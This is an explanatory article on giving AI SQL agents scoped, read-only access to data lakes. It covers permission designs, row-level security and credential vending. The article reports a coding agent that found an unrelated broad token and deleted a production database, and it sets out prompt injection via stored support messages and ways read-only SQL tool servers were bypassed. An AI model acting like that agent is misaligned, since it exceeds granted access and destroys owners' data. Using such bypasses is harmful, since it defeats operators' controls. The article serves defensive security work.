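# Read-only, scoped database access for AI agents that write SQL over data lakes

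## What is a SQL agent over a data lake, and what has to be contained?

A SQL agent is a language model that answers questions about data by writing queries in SQL, the standard language for working with databases. It runs each query through a tool, reads the result, and may query again before it answers. A data lake is a large store of files, usually in cloud object storage, that software can read as tables. Companies connect the two so that an employee who doesn't know SQL can ask what the northern stores sold last week and get an answer in minutes. This is risky because the lake may hold most of the company's data, and usually nobody reviews the queries before they run.

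Some organizations already use these agents routinely. Anthropic (2026), describing its own data team's practice, reports that its model Claude handles 95% of the company's business analytics queries, though an AI company is not a typical employer. The software firm Redgate surveyed database professionals and found that the share of organizations using AI in database management rose from 15% to 44% in a year, according to Help Net Security's *Most teams accept higher risk for faster AI database work*. That figure covers every use of AI in database management, so the share running SQL agents is presumably smaller.

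### One question from start to finish

A hypothetical retailer has three tables in its data lake. `orders` holds 5 tebibytes (TiB) of data, where 1 TiB is 1,024 GiB, or about 1.1 trillion bytes. It has 20 columns of equal size and is split into 1,000 equal daily partitions, groups of files that a query can skip when it needs only certain days. `customers` lists names, email addresses and how much each person has spent. `support_messages` holds whatever outsiders type into the contact form. An analyst responsible for the northern region asks the agent what the northern stores sold last week.

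To answer, the model needs the schema, which gives the names of the tables and columns and the type of data in each column. *Reimagining Text-to-SQL* (Dave, Sarmah and Pasquali, 2026) defines the task as using a question and a schema to find the query that returns what the questioner meant. In its example, "How many orders were placed in 2023?" becomes a count of rows with a filter on the year column. Real questions are often vaguer. For the retailer, "sold" might mean ordered, shipped or paid for, and there could be a column for each.

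A tool server is a program that sits between the model and the data and runs the model's SQL. Many tool servers use the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a common standard for connecting models to tools. In *Both Ends Count! Just How Good are LLM Agents at Text-to-"Big SQL"?*, Eizaguirre, Tissen and Sánchez-Artigas (2026) built a deliberately simple agent whose four tools list the tables, fetch a schema, check a query and run it. At the retailer, such an agent would list the tables, pick `orders` and fetch its schema, perhaps with a few sample rows as a guide, then write a query that adds up the amounts for northern orders over the last seven days.

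In this design, a language model then checks the SQL for syntax errors. This step took between 42% and 72% of the total time across the ten models in the experiment. It does not check whether the analyst is allowed to see the rows, so it is not a safety control.

The tool server then submits the query to a query engine, such as Athena, BigQuery, Trino or Spark, which plans and runs SQL over the lake's files. The engine looks up `orders` in the catalog, a service that records which files make up each table and, often, who may read them. It reads the files it needs, computes the sum and returns the result to the tool server, which passes it to the model.

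The sample rows put real data in the model's context before it has tried to answer anything. If the model samples `support_messages`, that data includes text written by outsiders.

Eizaguirre and colleagues stopped their agent after its first executed query, because repeated corrections and reruns can run up a large bill. Agents in practical use usually get more freedom. *Inside OpenAI’s in-house data agent* (Xu, Suresh and Tang, 2026) describes one that examines its own intermediate results. If a bad filter makes a query return no rows, for example, the agent looks for the fault and tries again.

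An agent can run many queries for a single task. *Supporting Our AI Overlords* (Liu, Ponnapalli and colleagues, 2025) reports on 44 attempts by OpenAI's o3 model at 22 tasks, each of which needed data from two separate databases. The model ran an average of 12.67 SQL queries per attempt. It used only 1.26 of them to try to answer the whole question, and the rest to look through tables, check what values a column held, or try out part of an answer. About half of the attempts ended in a correct result. With hints, such as which column held the relevant information, the average fell to 10.38 queries.

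o3 is an old model by now and newer ones may explore differently, but some exploration seems unavoidable when the model starts out not knowing the data. Any control therefore has to apply to every query. A person who approves only the final one has missed about eleven others, and the model has already read their results.

### What a lake changes

In a conventional database, one program manages the data and nearly every request goes through it, so that program can enforce the rules. A data lake is split into separate components, which *The Data Lakehouse* (2023) lists as storage, file format, table format, catalog and compute engine. Lakes were loosely organized from the start. *On data lake architectures and metadata management* (2021) recounts that James Dixon originally described a data lake as a large store of raw, varied data from many sources, which people could explore without having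 to structure it until they had a question.

The files sit in shared storage in open formats such as Parquet, and several engines can work on them directly. *Towards Unified File Management for Data Lakehouse Systems* (2026) contrasts this arrangement with older systems, where data was accessible only through the system that stored it. Direct access is convenient for analysis but makes access control harder. Suppose the retailer sets a rule in its engine that blanks out the email column of `customers` for analysts. The addresses are still in the files, so a program with permission to read the storage can bypass the rule by opening the files without going through the engine.

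Deletion has a similar gap. As *GraphLake* (2026) explains, modern table formats handle an update by changing the metadata, the record of which files and rows currently make up the table, and leave the existing data files untouched. So if the retailer deletes a customer's row, the row may survive in an old file until a clean-up job removes it. An ordinary query through the engine wouldn't return the row, but someone reading the storage directly could still see it.

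A lake also makes many data sources available through one query engine. The OpenAI data platform that Xu and colleagues describe holds more than 600 petabytes in 70,000 datasets. At that scale, an account with too much access is a much bigger problem than in a database that serves a single application. Even at the small retailer, a single login might give access to the orders, customer records and support messages, even though the analyst's question requires only `orders`.

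Then there is money. Many lake engines base the bill on bytes scanned, the amount of stored data that a query reads. Formats like Parquet store each column separately, so a well-written query reads only the columns and days it needs. For the analyst's question that means two columns, region and amount, over seven partitions:

$$5\ \text{TiB} \times \frac{2}{20} \times \frac{7}{1000} \approx 3.6\ \text{GiB}$$

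If the model omits the date filter, the engine reads 512 GiB for the same two columns. If the query also selects every column, the engine reads the full 5 TiB, over 1,400 times as much as the question required. An analyst who doesn't read SQL is unlikely to notice the difference before the query runs.

Errors multiply the cost of querying. Eizaguirre and colleagues calculate the expected cost of a valid result as $C/p$, where $C$ is the cost of one attempt and $p$ is the fraction of attempts that give a valid result. A model that succeeds half the time therefore doubles the cost, which is negligible on a small table, but the choice of model starts to matter on large ones. In their tests, a 10% gap in accuracy between Claude Opus 4.5 and GPT-5.2 became far more expensive as the data grew. The formula assumes that someone notices wrong answers and retries until one is right. The researchers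 point out that a user may not notice when a query returns the wrong number of rows.

### Three aims inside the word "read-only"

A company that asks for "read-only access" for its agent usually wants three separate things: the agent changes nothing in the lake, nobody sees data they have no right to see, and there is a limit on what queries can cost.

Read-only access mainly addresses one requirement, that the agent change nothing. This is harder to guarantee than it sounds, because a read-only setting in the tool server can fail while the account behind it still has write permission. Even a strict ban on writes would allow a query that returns every email address in `customers`, or one that scans all 5 TiB of `orders` because the model left out a date filter.

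Protecting against one of these harms does little to protect against the others. The `customers` table is small compared with `orders`, so a query that copies all of its email addresses would cost almost nothing and would not trigger a spending cap. A query that totals all sales since the first partition would cost much more but may be harmless.

### Where the trouble comes from

The most common source of trouble is the AI model making a mistake. Anthropic reports that its analytics agent is about 95% accurate, so about one answer in twenty is wrong. On the company's tests, accuracy never exceeded 21% without written guides telling Claude which tables to use and how. Adding the guides raised it above 95%, but it fell to about 65% within a month as the data changed and the guides went out of date. Anthropic now updates the guides together with the data models they describe. It still has no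 robust solution for wrong answers that look plausible and that people use without objection.

At the retailer, a wrong answer might be a sales total that counts some orders twice because the model joined two tables badly. Similar carelessness can cause the other kinds of harm, also without anyone intending it. A missing date filter costs money, and a model that pulls in `customers` when `orders` would have been enough may put names and email addresses into a chat where nobody asked for them.

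A user can also ask for data they aren't allowed to see. The northern analyst might request the email addresses of the biggest spenders in the south out of curiosity, to take them to a new job, or without knowing that the southern data is off limits. A more accurate model wouldn't prevent this, because the SQL may already do exactly what the analyst asked. If the tool server's account can read every region, only a refusal by the model would stop the query.

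The third party to worry about is an outsider with no password and no access to the lake. Anybody can write to the retailer through its contact form, and the text is stored in `support_messages`. An outsider only needs a reason to expect that an agent will someday read the message. When the analyst asks for a summary of last week's complaints, the model reads that text in the same stream as its legitimate instructions. Prompt injection is text that a model reads as data but follows as an instruction.

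### Least privilege and the confused deputy

The standard response to these risks is the principle of least privilege, which is much older than language models. It holds that every program and user should have only the permissions their job requires. This limits the damage that a mistake or a successful trick can do, though it does not prevent mistakes. To answer the analyst's sales question, the agent needs to read the northern rows of `orders`. It does not need email addresses, data from the southern region, or write access.

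An agent's job, though, is hard to define in advance. A program that prints the weekly sales report runs the same few queries every Monday, so an administrator can grant it access to exactly the tables it needs. The analyst using an agent may ask about sales today, returns tomorrow and complaints on Friday. Giving the tool server one broad account would cover any question, but it would also create the risk of a confused deputy, a program that someone tricks into using its own powers on their behalf.

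Hardy's *The Confused Deputy* describes the original case, at Tymshare, a company that sold time on shared computers. Staff had given a compiler permission to write files in its home directory so that it could store usage statistics there. The company's billing records were in the same directory. Users could name a file to receive the compiler's debugging output, and one of them named the billing file. The operating system checked whether the compiler could write to that file, found that it could, and let it overwrite the records.

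Every part worked as its designers intended. Hardy argues that the compiler had authority from two sources, its own permission and that of the user who ran it, and had no way to indicate which it was using. Tymshare first tried a command that let a program switch between the two, but some programs soon needed more than two. Hardy preferred capabilities, which are tokens that both identify a file and grant the right to use it. A user would have to give the compiler a token for the output file, so a user with no right to the billing records could not choose them as the output file.

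A tool server with a company-wide account is in much the same position as that compiler. When the northern analyst asks for southern customers, the engine checks the tool server's permissions instead of the analyst's and returns the rows. If the query ran with the analyst's permissions, the engine would refuse it, as Tymshare's operating system should have refused to open the billing file. The planted message in `support_messages` is a harder case. The agent reads it while working for the analyst, with permissions the analyst legitimately has, so the engine will run any query the message prompts that those permissions allow. If the agent can also send an email or make a web request, the outsider may get data that only the analyst was entitled to read.

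## Whose permissions should a generated query run with?

A query engine limits what a query can read based on the account that submitted it. Unless the tool server passes on more information, the engine can't identify who asked the question or which agent wrote the SQL. The choice of account therefore limits what a mistaken or tricked model can read, whatever instructions the company has given it.

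A company has four main options. It can run queries under one account shared by many applications, under a separate account for each agent, or with the permissions of the person who asked. It can also restrict each query to data that both the person and the agent may read.

### One account for everyone, or one per agent

The easiest choice is a shared service account, a login that belongs to software instead of a person. The retailer probably already has one for its dashboards, and connecting the tool server to it takes a few minutes. Because every query runs with the same permissions, the tool server can share a few open connections among all users and reuse a stored answer when a second person asks the same question.

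But a shared account must be able to read whatever any of its users needs. If the finance team's dashboards also use the account, a tricked agent working for the northern analyst can read finance data, southern orders and every customer's email address. The company can add its own checks in the application, but then it has two sets of rules to maintain. Databricks, which sells a data lake platform with a catalog called Unity Catalog, warns that an application with its own rules won't pick up changes made in the catalog.

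Giving each agent a separate account narrows its access. Google Cloud's *Best practices for securing agent interactions with Model Context Protocol* recommends a dedicated account with only the permissions the agent needs, and advises against reusing an old account that has broad permissions. If an agent reads sensitive data and also writes to a log, Google suggests using two accounts, so that the one with access to the data doesn't need write permission.

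Starburst, which sells a query engine, takes a similar approach. Starburst's security chief, Paras Malhotra, explains in Help Net Security's *Treating AI agents like service accounts for federated query security* that each outside agent gets an account with a documented purpose. Malhotra also wants every credential to have an expiry date and an owner who answers for the agent's behavior. This takes administrative work, since someone has to set up each account, review its permissions and remember to delete it.

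An agent account works well when all of the agent's users are allowed to see the same data, or when the agent runs on a schedule and has no user. It works badly for the retailer, whose northern and southern analysts would share one sales agent. The agent's account would need access to both regions' orders, so the northern analyst could still prompt the model to return southern orders. The retailer could run a separate copy of the agent for each set of permissions, but Databricks points out that in complex cases this might mean one copy per user.

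### The user's own permissions

User pass-through means running the agent's query with the permissions of the person who asked. Microsoft's *Audit Frontier AI Agents with SQL MCP Server* (2026) explains how the company's tool server does this. The analyst signs in through Entra ID, Microsoft's login service, and receives a token, a temporary proof of identity. The agent forwards the token to the tool server, which exchanges it for one the database accepts, then connects as the analyst.

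Running a query with the current user's permissions largely deals with the confused deputy problem, because a tricked agent can reach only the data that user can. For a finance director, that may still be a large part of the lake.

Pass-through also uses more computing resources. Microsoft requires customers to turn off the tool server's cache, because an answer computed for one user might contain rows that another isn't allowed to see. The server also keeps a separate pool of database connections for each user. On the retailer's lake, if 40 people in the northern office asked for last week's sales, the engine might read the same 3.6 GiB 40 times, or 144 GiB in all. Microsoft describes its version as a preview, and it works only with Microsoft SQL databases and Entra ID.

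Databricks' *Authentication for AI agents* describes pass-through for a lake platform, also in preview, and one way it can fail. If the user's token doesn't arrive, a standard function in the agent's code switches to the agent's own account without reporting an error. The agent then returns normal-looking answers under the wrong permissions. Databricks recommends adding a temporary tool that returns the current identity, and trying it with a second user to check that each request runs as the user who made it. Giving the agent's own account no access to user-specific tables would also help, because a lost token would then produce an error instead of an answer.

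### Why the user's permissions are still too broad

The northern analyst can read every column and every day of the northern orders. A query for last week's sales needs only two of the 20 columns and seven of the 1,000 days, which is 0.07% of that data. The analyst may also have access to tables unrelated to the question. Snowflake's *AI Access Controls* gives a similar example, in which a financial analyst with access to confidential forecasts and customer records asks a chatbot for regional revenue growth.

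Most employees never use most of the data they can access. An agent with the same permissions could read much of it within minutes, possibly because of an instruction in a support message that the employee never saw. Databricks limits the user's token to particular services before the agent gets it, but an agent whose token covers SQL can still query every table that its user can.

The remaining option is to give the agent a ceiling of its own and allow only the overlap. If $P_{\text{user}}$ is the set of things the user may do and $P_{\text{agent}}$ the set of things the agent may do, the query gets their intersection:

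$$P_{\text{query}} = P_{\text{user}} \cap P_{\text{agent}}$$

Red Hat's *When an AI agent acts on your behalf* (2026) applies this rule to chains of agents. If the analyst's agent hands part of the work to another agent, the query may read only data that the analyst and both agents are all allowed to read, so each handover can remove permissions but never add any.

The data platform Snowflake has built such a ceiling into its engine. According to Snowflake's *Restricted Session Scope for agents*, an administrator sets the ceiling, and the agent never gets more access than the user's own roles (named sets of permissions) allow. Users can tighten the ceiling for their own sessions, for example by making an agent read-only while it works on production data. Snowflake's *Restricted caller's rights* applies the same idea to stored programs, which run with only those of the caller's permissions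 that an administrator has expressly allowed.

The ceiling works only if Snowflake detects an agent. According to the technology firm Classmethod, Snowflake recognizes its own agents, connections through the tool server it manages, and accounts or login systems that an administrator has marked as belonging to agents. The ceiling does not apply to ordinary sessions, so an agent that logged in with the analyst's normal password would presumably have all of the analyst's permissions.

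The overlap takes more work to maintain than pass-through, because administrators must manage the agent's permissions as well as the user's. It will also confuse some users when the agent refuses to read a table they can open themselves. Still, it seems the best of the four designs where the data is sensitive and users have different rights, because a query can read only what both the user and the agent are permitted to read.

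Even the overlap doesn't quite achieve least privilege, because the agent's ceiling stays the same for every question. A company could try to set a new ceiling for each question, but it would need a way to work out which data the question requires. If a language model did that, text that tricked the model might also raise the ceiling.

### Setting the limits inside the engine

Whichever account a query runs under, the engine needs rules about what that account may read. The simplest rule is a grant on a table, which might let a role read all of `orders`. Some engines also offer grants on single columns. Google Cloud recommends these for agents, so that an agent with access to a customer table still can't read the columns that hold personal details. The engine refuses any query that tries to read one of those columns.

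A view is a stored query that people can read like a table. The retailer could create one with only the northern rows of `orders` and the columns that analysts use, then give the agent's role access to the view but not to the table. The protection depends on who can edit the view. By default, Databricks lets only the owner edit it, because anyone else might add data they have no right to see.

With views alone, the retailer would need a separate view for each region, or one whose rows depend on who runs the query. Row-level security puts the rule on the table. Each time a query touches `orders`, the engine checks who is running it and hides the rows that person may not see. The northern and southern analysts can then send identical SQL and get different results. If the model omits the region filter, the northern analyst still gets only northern rows.

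Row-level restrictions can make an answer misleading. Suppose the northern analyst asks for the company's total sales. The engine adds up only the rows the analyst is allowed to see, and the model may present the northern total as the company's because nothing in the result shows that rows are missing. The tool server should therefore include the applicable restrictions in the model's context.

Column masking hides a column's values from some users by replacing them with blanks or substitutes. Databricks lets a mask depend on other columns, so the retailer could show an email address only to staff in the customer's own region. A mask on one table doesn't protect copies of the data elsewhere, a common problem in lakes because people often save query results as new tables. Databricks can instead attach a policy to a tag such as "email address", and the policy applies to every column with that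 tag across a catalog, including columns in new tables if someone tags them.

It also matters what an engine does when it can't apply a rule. Old versions of Databricks software don't support row filters or masks, and they return no data from a table that has them, which is inconvenient but much safer than returning everything.

For the retailer's sales agent, an overlap design might use these grants:

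| Data | The analyst may read | The agent may read | A query may read |
|---|---|---|---|
| `orders` | Northern rows, all columns | All rows, but only date, region, store and amount | Northern rows, but only date, region, store and amount |
| `customers` | Northern customers, all columns | All customers, with names and email addresses masked | Northern customers, with names and email addresses masked |
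| `support_messages` | All messages | Nothing | Nothing |
| Any other table | Whatever the job requires | Nothing | Nothing |

The southern analyst can use the same agent with the same agent permissions, because row-level security determines which rows each analyst can see. The agent cannot query a new table until an administrator adds it to the agent's permissions.

These grants prevent the agent from summarizing last week's complaints, which the analyst may well want on Friday. The retailer could give that job to a second agent that reads only `support_messages`. The separation would hold only if the two agents kept their results apart, since a model that received both could combine them. Permitted answers can also reveal values that the engine hides, and no grant in the table prevents this.

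### Where the engine gets the user's identity

Row-level security works only if the engine has the correct user identity. With pass-through, the engine gets that identity from the user's login. With a shared or agent account, the tool server has to supply it separately, which is easy to do badly.

Suppose the tool that runs SQL has one field for the query and another for the user's name, and the model fills in both. Usually it will enter the northern analyst's name. But its output depends on everything it has read, including the analyst's claims about who they are and any text from the lake. If any of this leads it to enter the southern manager's name, the engine will apply the southern manager's rule and return southern rows. Tymshare's compiler had much the same weakness, because it used its own authority to access a file the user chose.

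Google Cloud illustrates the problem with the example of a chat agent that helps shoppers look up their orders. The agent's account can read every order, and Google warns that telling the model to enforce the access rules is usually not enough. It recommends a narrower tool for looking up an order, in which software the agent can't control fills in the customer's identity.

The tool server should take the user's identity from the authenticated session, the record of who has logged in, and give the model no field for it. The same applies to anything else that decides which rows a person sees, such as a region or job title. If a row rule reads the user's name from a session setting that SQL can change, as some databases allow, the company has to lock that setting so the model's query can't change it.

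Google's narrow tool avoids the problem by giving up free-form SQL, which query rewriting can preserve. *From Prompt Injections to SQL Injection Attacks* (Pedro, Carreira and colleagues, 2025) describes a program that changes the model's SQL before the database runs it. A developer lists the sensitive tables and writes a condition for each, such as "only rows that belong to the current user". The program then replaces every mention of a listed table with a subquery (a smaller query inside the main one) that selects only the rows meeting the condition.

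If the retailer did this, a query that added up all of `orders` would add up only the northern orders. The model's SQL would work as before but on a smaller table. Pedro and colleagues took the idea from databases, which handle a view by replacing its name with the query that defines it.

Their experiments date from 2023 and used GPT-3.5, so they are mainly of historical interest as a test of models. But the rewriter doesn't depend on the model. In a bookstore application with about two million reviews, it added an average of 1.87 milliseconds to a query. Of their seven attacks, it stopped the two in which a user tried to read other people's data. The other five required other defenses. Three of these changed or deleted data directly, and two began with text planted in the database.

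A rewriter used only to protect rows can still leave some exposed. It can't protect a table that isn't on its list, such as last month's copy of `customers`. A view or stored function may read a listed table without the table's name appearing in the model's query, which leaves the rewriter nothing to replace. The rewriter also has to interpret SQL exactly as the engine does, and a lake may have several engines with slightly different SQL dialects. It should reject any query it can't interpret instead of passing it on unchanged.

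PostgreSQL has had row-level security since 2016, so it can restrict access to individual rows. Pedro and colleagues used PostgreSQL in their experiments but wrote that database permissions work only on whole tables, which is partly why they turned to rewriting queries. Row-level security is usually the better choice where an engine has it, because the engine already identifies the tables a query uses, so no second program has to. A rewriter makes more sense for an engine without row-level security.

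### The files behind the tables

All these rules apply only to queries that go through the engine. Microsoft, which offers Databricks on its cloud, warns that giving people or programs direct access to the storage "bypasses Unity Catalog", exposes data to unauthorized access and makes auditing harder.

An administrator may not notice that such a route exists. AWS Lake Formation manages permissions for data lakes on Amazon's cloud. AWS's *Hybrid access mode* describes a setting that applies Lake Formation's rules only to chosen users, while everyone else reaches the same data through Amazon's general storage permissions. This helps a company move to Lake Formation gradually, but in the meantime, someone who checks only the Lake Formation grants could be wrong about who can read a table.

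Sometimes the query engine itself provides a way around table permissions. On Azure Databricks, the ANY FILE privilege lets a user read files directly and so bypass an older type of table permission. Microsoft advises caution with this privilege. A company should therefore check whether its SQL agent can query files directly as well as tables.

The engine itself also needs access to the files. The more careful way to grant it is credential vending, in which the catalog checks a request and then issues a temporary credential for only the files that request needs. A company could instead give the engine a permanent key to all the storage, but anyone who obtained that key could read everything.

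Many lakes use Apache Iceberg, an open table format, and several Iceberg catalogs support credential vending. Apache Polaris, an open-source catalog, can return a short-lived credential when an engine loads a table (*Vended Credentials Reference*), so the engine needs no permanent access to the storage. In Google Cloud's version, the credential covers the table's own file paths and can be read-only when the query doesn't need to write (*Credential vending overview*).

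In June 2026 AWS extended Lake Formation's table permissions to programs that read files directly. AWS's *Accessing Amazon S3 locations* explains how this works. When a Spark job requests a file, a plugin intercepts the request and sends it to Lake Formation, which finds the table that the file belongs to and checks the caller's permissions on it. If the caller may read the whole table, Lake Formation issues a temporary credential for the table's storage location, and the plugin uses the credential to fetch the file.

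Storage permissions apply to whole files, so they can't hide the southern rows inside a file or blank out a column. AWS therefore issues these credentials only to callers who may read every column and row of the table. Anyone subject to a filter has to use an engine that AWS trusts to apply it, such as Athena. Databricks' *Unity Catalog credential vending for external system access* describes a similar limit, which excludes tables with row filters or column masks, as well as all views.

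A credential for a location may also give access to more than the current table. If a folder has no registered table of its own, AWS applies the permissions of the nearest registered folder above it. Suppose the retailer registered a table at the top of its storage and kept unregistered exports in a folder below. Permission to read the table could then also give access to the exports and to any old files there that still hold deleted rows.

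*Cross-engine attribute-based access controls (ABAC)* describes a Databricks beta feature that applies row rules to queries from outside engines. Databricks' own computers read the protected table, remove what the user may not see, and send the rest to the outside engine. Customers pay for the extra computing, outside engines can read such tables but not write to them, and large aggregations may run more slowly. Databricks has also proposed that Iceberg catalogs exchange labels describing how engines should treat the data. That would be less centralized, but it would require trusting each engine to follow the labels.

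The retailer's agent doesn't need this direct access. According to AWS's *How Athena accesses data registered with Lake Formation*, Lake Formation checks the permissions for each query and gives the temporary credential to Athena. The model and the tool server only send SQL and receive results, so the retailer doesn't have to give either one access to the storage.

### Credentials the agent can find

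An agent may also get hold of credentials that nobody meant to give it. In 2026, a coding agent that had done so deleted the production database of PocketOS, which makes car rental software. The agent was Cursor, running Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6. According to ITPro's *Nine seconds was all it took*, it was working on a routine task in a test environment when it ran into a problem with a credential.

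The agent decided to fix the problem by deleting a storage volume, and looked for a token that would let it. Financial Express' *AI Agent just destroyed our production data and confessed in writing* reports that the agent found one in an unrelated file and deleted the volume in nine seconds. Jer Crane, the founder of PocketOS, had created the token only to manage web domains and didn't know that it could also delete data.

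Mahmoud Abdelwahab of Railway, the company that hosted the database, explains in *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that* that the token had the broadest of several access levels. Narrower tokens existed, but the process for creating a token didn't make the choice obvious. Users had 48 hours to undo a deletion made on Railway's website, but the API the agent used deleted data immediately. Railway recovered the database and now applies the 48-hour delay in both places.

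The incident involved a coding agent and no data lake, but the same thing could happen to the retailer. Unlike a model that can only call a SQL tool, a general coding agent with a database connection can often search a disk for passwords, and the analyst's laptop might contain a storage key from an old project. With that key, the agent could bypass every grant and mask in the engine. Snowflake's ceiling for agents wouldn't help either, because the agent would read files without opening a Snowflake session.

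After the deletion, Aaron Rose of the security company Check Point told ITPro that an agent needs its own account with as few permissions as possible. That is sensible advice, but it wouldn't have been enough here, because the agent went beyond the access PocketOS meant it to use. PocketOS also needed to keep other credentials out of the agent's reach.

One way to keep the tool server's password from the agent is to run the server on a different machine. Tokens that expire quickly also help. Abdelwahab recommends Railway's tool server, which has the user sign in through a browser and choose which projects the agent may manage, and leaves no token on the disk. This protects the new connection, but an old token in a forgotten file remains dangerous until someone deletes or cancels it.

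### Recording who asked for what

When something goes wrong, the company needs to find out who asked the question, which agent handled it and what SQL it ran. The identity a query runs under determines how much of this the database can record by itself. Microsoft notes that when a tool server uses its own login, the database's audit log shows only that login. If the retailer found a query for southern email addresses there, it couldn't tell from the log which analyst's question had led to it.

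Pass-through puts the analyst's name in the log, which by itself can make it look as if the analyst wrote the query. Azure SQL, Microsoft's cloud database, therefore has a separate field for the application that connected on the user's behalf.

Other systems can keep both the user's and the agent's identities in the token itself. Diagrid, a software company, describes two types of token under RFC 8693, a standard for exchanging tokens. An impersonation token identifies only the user, while a delegation token keeps the user as its subject and names the agent in an additional field, so each system that receives it can record both. In Red Hat's version, the token lists every agent in the chain.

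The question is still missing, and one question can lead to a dozen queries, so the tool server needs to log a session identifier with each query to connect them. Google Cloud recommends recording the user, the session, the tool, the exact SQL, and whether the query ran automatically or a person approved it. Google Cloud doesn't log ordinary data reads by default, so the customer has to turn that logging on.

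Starburst's log contains the user's question, the generated SQL, the user's identity, the data the agent was allowed to use and the result. Even so, Malhotra told Help Net Security that attribution is not fully solved. The company can tell what ran and for whom, but not always whether a bad query came from a malicious request or a mistake by the model.

Direct file access needs to be logged separately. When Lake Formation issues a file credential, AWS records who received it, when, and for which table and location. It also links later file reads to that credential. Someone who uses a permanent storage key never requests a credential from Lake Formation, so the company would have to look for their reads in the storage logs, which can show the file but not which rows the reader wanted.

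A log that includes query results can leak data, because it may contain names and email addresses that the engine would hide from most employees. The retailer should therefore restrict access to the log at least as tightly as access to the tables, and may prefer to record the number of rows returned instead of the rows.

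## What makes access read-only, and why have read-only modes failed?

The retailer's grants let its sales agent read four columns of the northern orders. If the account the tool server uses can also write, a mistaken query could still delete or overwrite those orders.

A company can prevent this with a read-only role, which is a database account that has no permission to write. It can also use a read-only mode, a restriction that the tool server or the session applies regardless of the account's permissions. A mode is tempting because it usually takes one setting and no help from a database administrator, but it is unreliable. Hildebrand (2026), in *How to Hack "Read-Only" SQL MCP Servers Online (Fast)*, reports testing 19 supposedly read-only tool servers and finding vulnerabilities in 18 of them, each within 30 minutes. A faulty mode may do no damage if the account behind it can't write,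 but a company has the most reason to rely on a mode when the account can write.

### Seven ways to stop a write

The table lists the main controls, roughly from weakest to strongest.

| Control | How it works | What must go wrong for a write to happen |
|---|---|---|
| Instruction in the prompt | Asks the model not to write | The model makes a mistake or follows other text |
| Text check | Looks for forbidden words, or at how the SQL begins | A write takes a form that the check doesn't recognize |
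| SQL parser with an allowlist | Breaks the SQL into parts and accepts only listed kinds | The parser skips a part, or a listed function has side effects |
| Read-only transaction | Makes the database reject writes until the transaction ends | The SQL ends the transaction, or makes a change that the transaction allows |
| Read-only role | Leaves the account without permission to write | An administrator grants too much, a function lends the account more power, or the engine has a bug |
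| Replica or separate copy | Keeps the agent's queries away from the original | The agent can reach the original some other way |
| Read-only file credential | Makes the storage service refuse changes to files | Someone issues too broad a credential, or the engine uses a different one |

An instruction in the prompt takes almost no effort to add. *Best practices for AI agents*, from the PostgreSQL hosting company Tiger Data, suggests telling a coding agent which databases are in production and that it must treat them as read-only. Tiger Data says this reduces mistakes, but an instruction can't be expected to do much more.

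A text check treats SQL as a string of characters. A parser works out which statements, tables and functions the SQL contains, much as the engine does before running it. Either can use a blocklist, which rejects whatever is on it, or an allowlist, which accepts only what is on it. An allowlist is safer because developers forget to list commands, and an omission at worst blocks a legitimate query, whereas a blocklist lets the forgotten command run.

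A transaction is a group of statements that the database saves or discards together. In a read-only transaction, PostgreSQL rejects writes to ordinary tables, so protection depends much less on how the SQL is worded. But a session that can start such a transaction can normally end it too.

Read-only sessions have a similar weakness. *SQL Query Engine* (Ijaz, 2026) describes a system that makes every connection read-only through the driver, the library a program uses to talk to the database. PostgreSQL normally lets a session switch this setting off, so it protects better against a model's mistakes than against deliberate tampering. Tiger Data offers a stricter mode that the server enforces and the session can't change.

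With a read-only role, the engine checks the account's permissions on every table that a statement reads or changes. Rewording the SQL can't give the account a permission it lacks.

A replica is a second database that continuously copies the first, and a PostgreSQL replica accepts no writes. Tiger Data also suggests a fork, a separate copy that the agent can change and the company can throw away. Either one costs money to run and contains the same personal data as the original, so it needs the same rules about who can read what. Formats such as Iceberg let a query read last week's version of a lake table, but that version is not a separate copy. It shares data files with the current version, so anyone who can delete those files can damage both.

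Read-only file credentials suit lakes particularly well. If the engine has only a read-only credential for the `orders` files, the storage service will reject any change to them, even if the engine has accepted the write. The catalog needs separate protection, because an account that can drop tables there could make `orders` unavailable in the engine without changing any data files.

### How a SELECT can change things

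A tool server that accepts only SELECT, the SQL command for reading data, may still be unsafe because a SELECT can call functions. A function is a small program that the engine runs to get a value. Some are harmless, such as the one that adds up sales, but others can update a table, change a setting, disconnect another user or contact another machine while the engine answers the query.

The reading tool in ExecuteAutomation's tool server checked only that the text started with SELECT. According to OSV's *GHSA-65hm-pwj5-73pw* (2025), an entry in a public database of software flaws, this allowed calls to stored functions that update data and to PostgreSQL's administrative functions. Liran Tal, who reported the flaw, used the tool to find a long-running query and stop it. The list of running queries also shows their text, which may contain a customer's name or email address. The check also let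 further statements follow the SELECT.

A read-only transaction would have blocked the function that updates a table, but not the one that stops a query. PostgreSQL separately restricts an ordinary account to stopping queries that belong to its own role. This helps if each person or agent has a separate account, but if all the analysts' agents share one account, they also share a role, so one agent can stop another's queries.

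Functions can also undermine a read-only role by creating another confused deputy inside the database. A PostgreSQL function normally runs with the caller's permissions, but its author can make it run with the owner's. Suppose an administrator at the retailer wrote such a function to remove canceled orders. PostgreSQL lets every account call a new function unless an administrator withdraws that right, so a role with no write permission could delete rows by calling it.

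A role with only read grants can still write through a function that runs with its owner's permissions, if the owner can write. Apart from this exception, Vivek (2026), in *MCP Servers for SQL*, is nearly right to argue that such a role can't write no matter what SQL arrives. A read-only transaction would block these writes, because PostgreSQL applies it inside the function as well. It therefore makes sense to use both read-only grants and read-only transactions, and to review which functions the agent's role may call.

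### More than one statement in a call

The best-known failure involved a PostgreSQL tool server that Anthropic published as a reference for other developers. Datadog Security Labs' *MCP vulnerability case study* (August 21, 2025) explains that for each call, the server took a connection from a pool, started a read-only transaction, ran the model's SQL, discarded any changes and returned the connection to the pool.

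The design depended on each call containing one statement, but the library that sent the SQL to PostgreSQL accepted several, separated by semicolons. An attacker could end the read-only transaction and then write with all the account's permissions. The server's rollback afterward undid nothing, because no transaction was open. A chatbot user without direct access to the server could do this by asking the model to run the SQL under some pretext.

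The patched server sends the SQL as a prepared statement, which PostgreSQL limits to a single SQL statement. It also closes the database session after every call, so nothing carries over to the next one.

The fix was harder to get to users than to write. The first release, in November 2024, contained the flaw, and a researcher reported it eight days later. Datadog independently reported it on April 1, 2025, and supplied a patch. Zed Industries, which maintained its own version of the server, released the fix on April 9. On May 29, Anthropic corrected its source code and archived the server, but didn't release a corrected package. In August, people were still downloading the vulnerable package about 21,000 times a week. A company that uses an open-source tool server should therefore check that its installed package contains the fix, even if the source code has been corrected.

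Node.js Security describes the same assumption in a tool server from the database company Xata, whose maintainers removed the code altogether.

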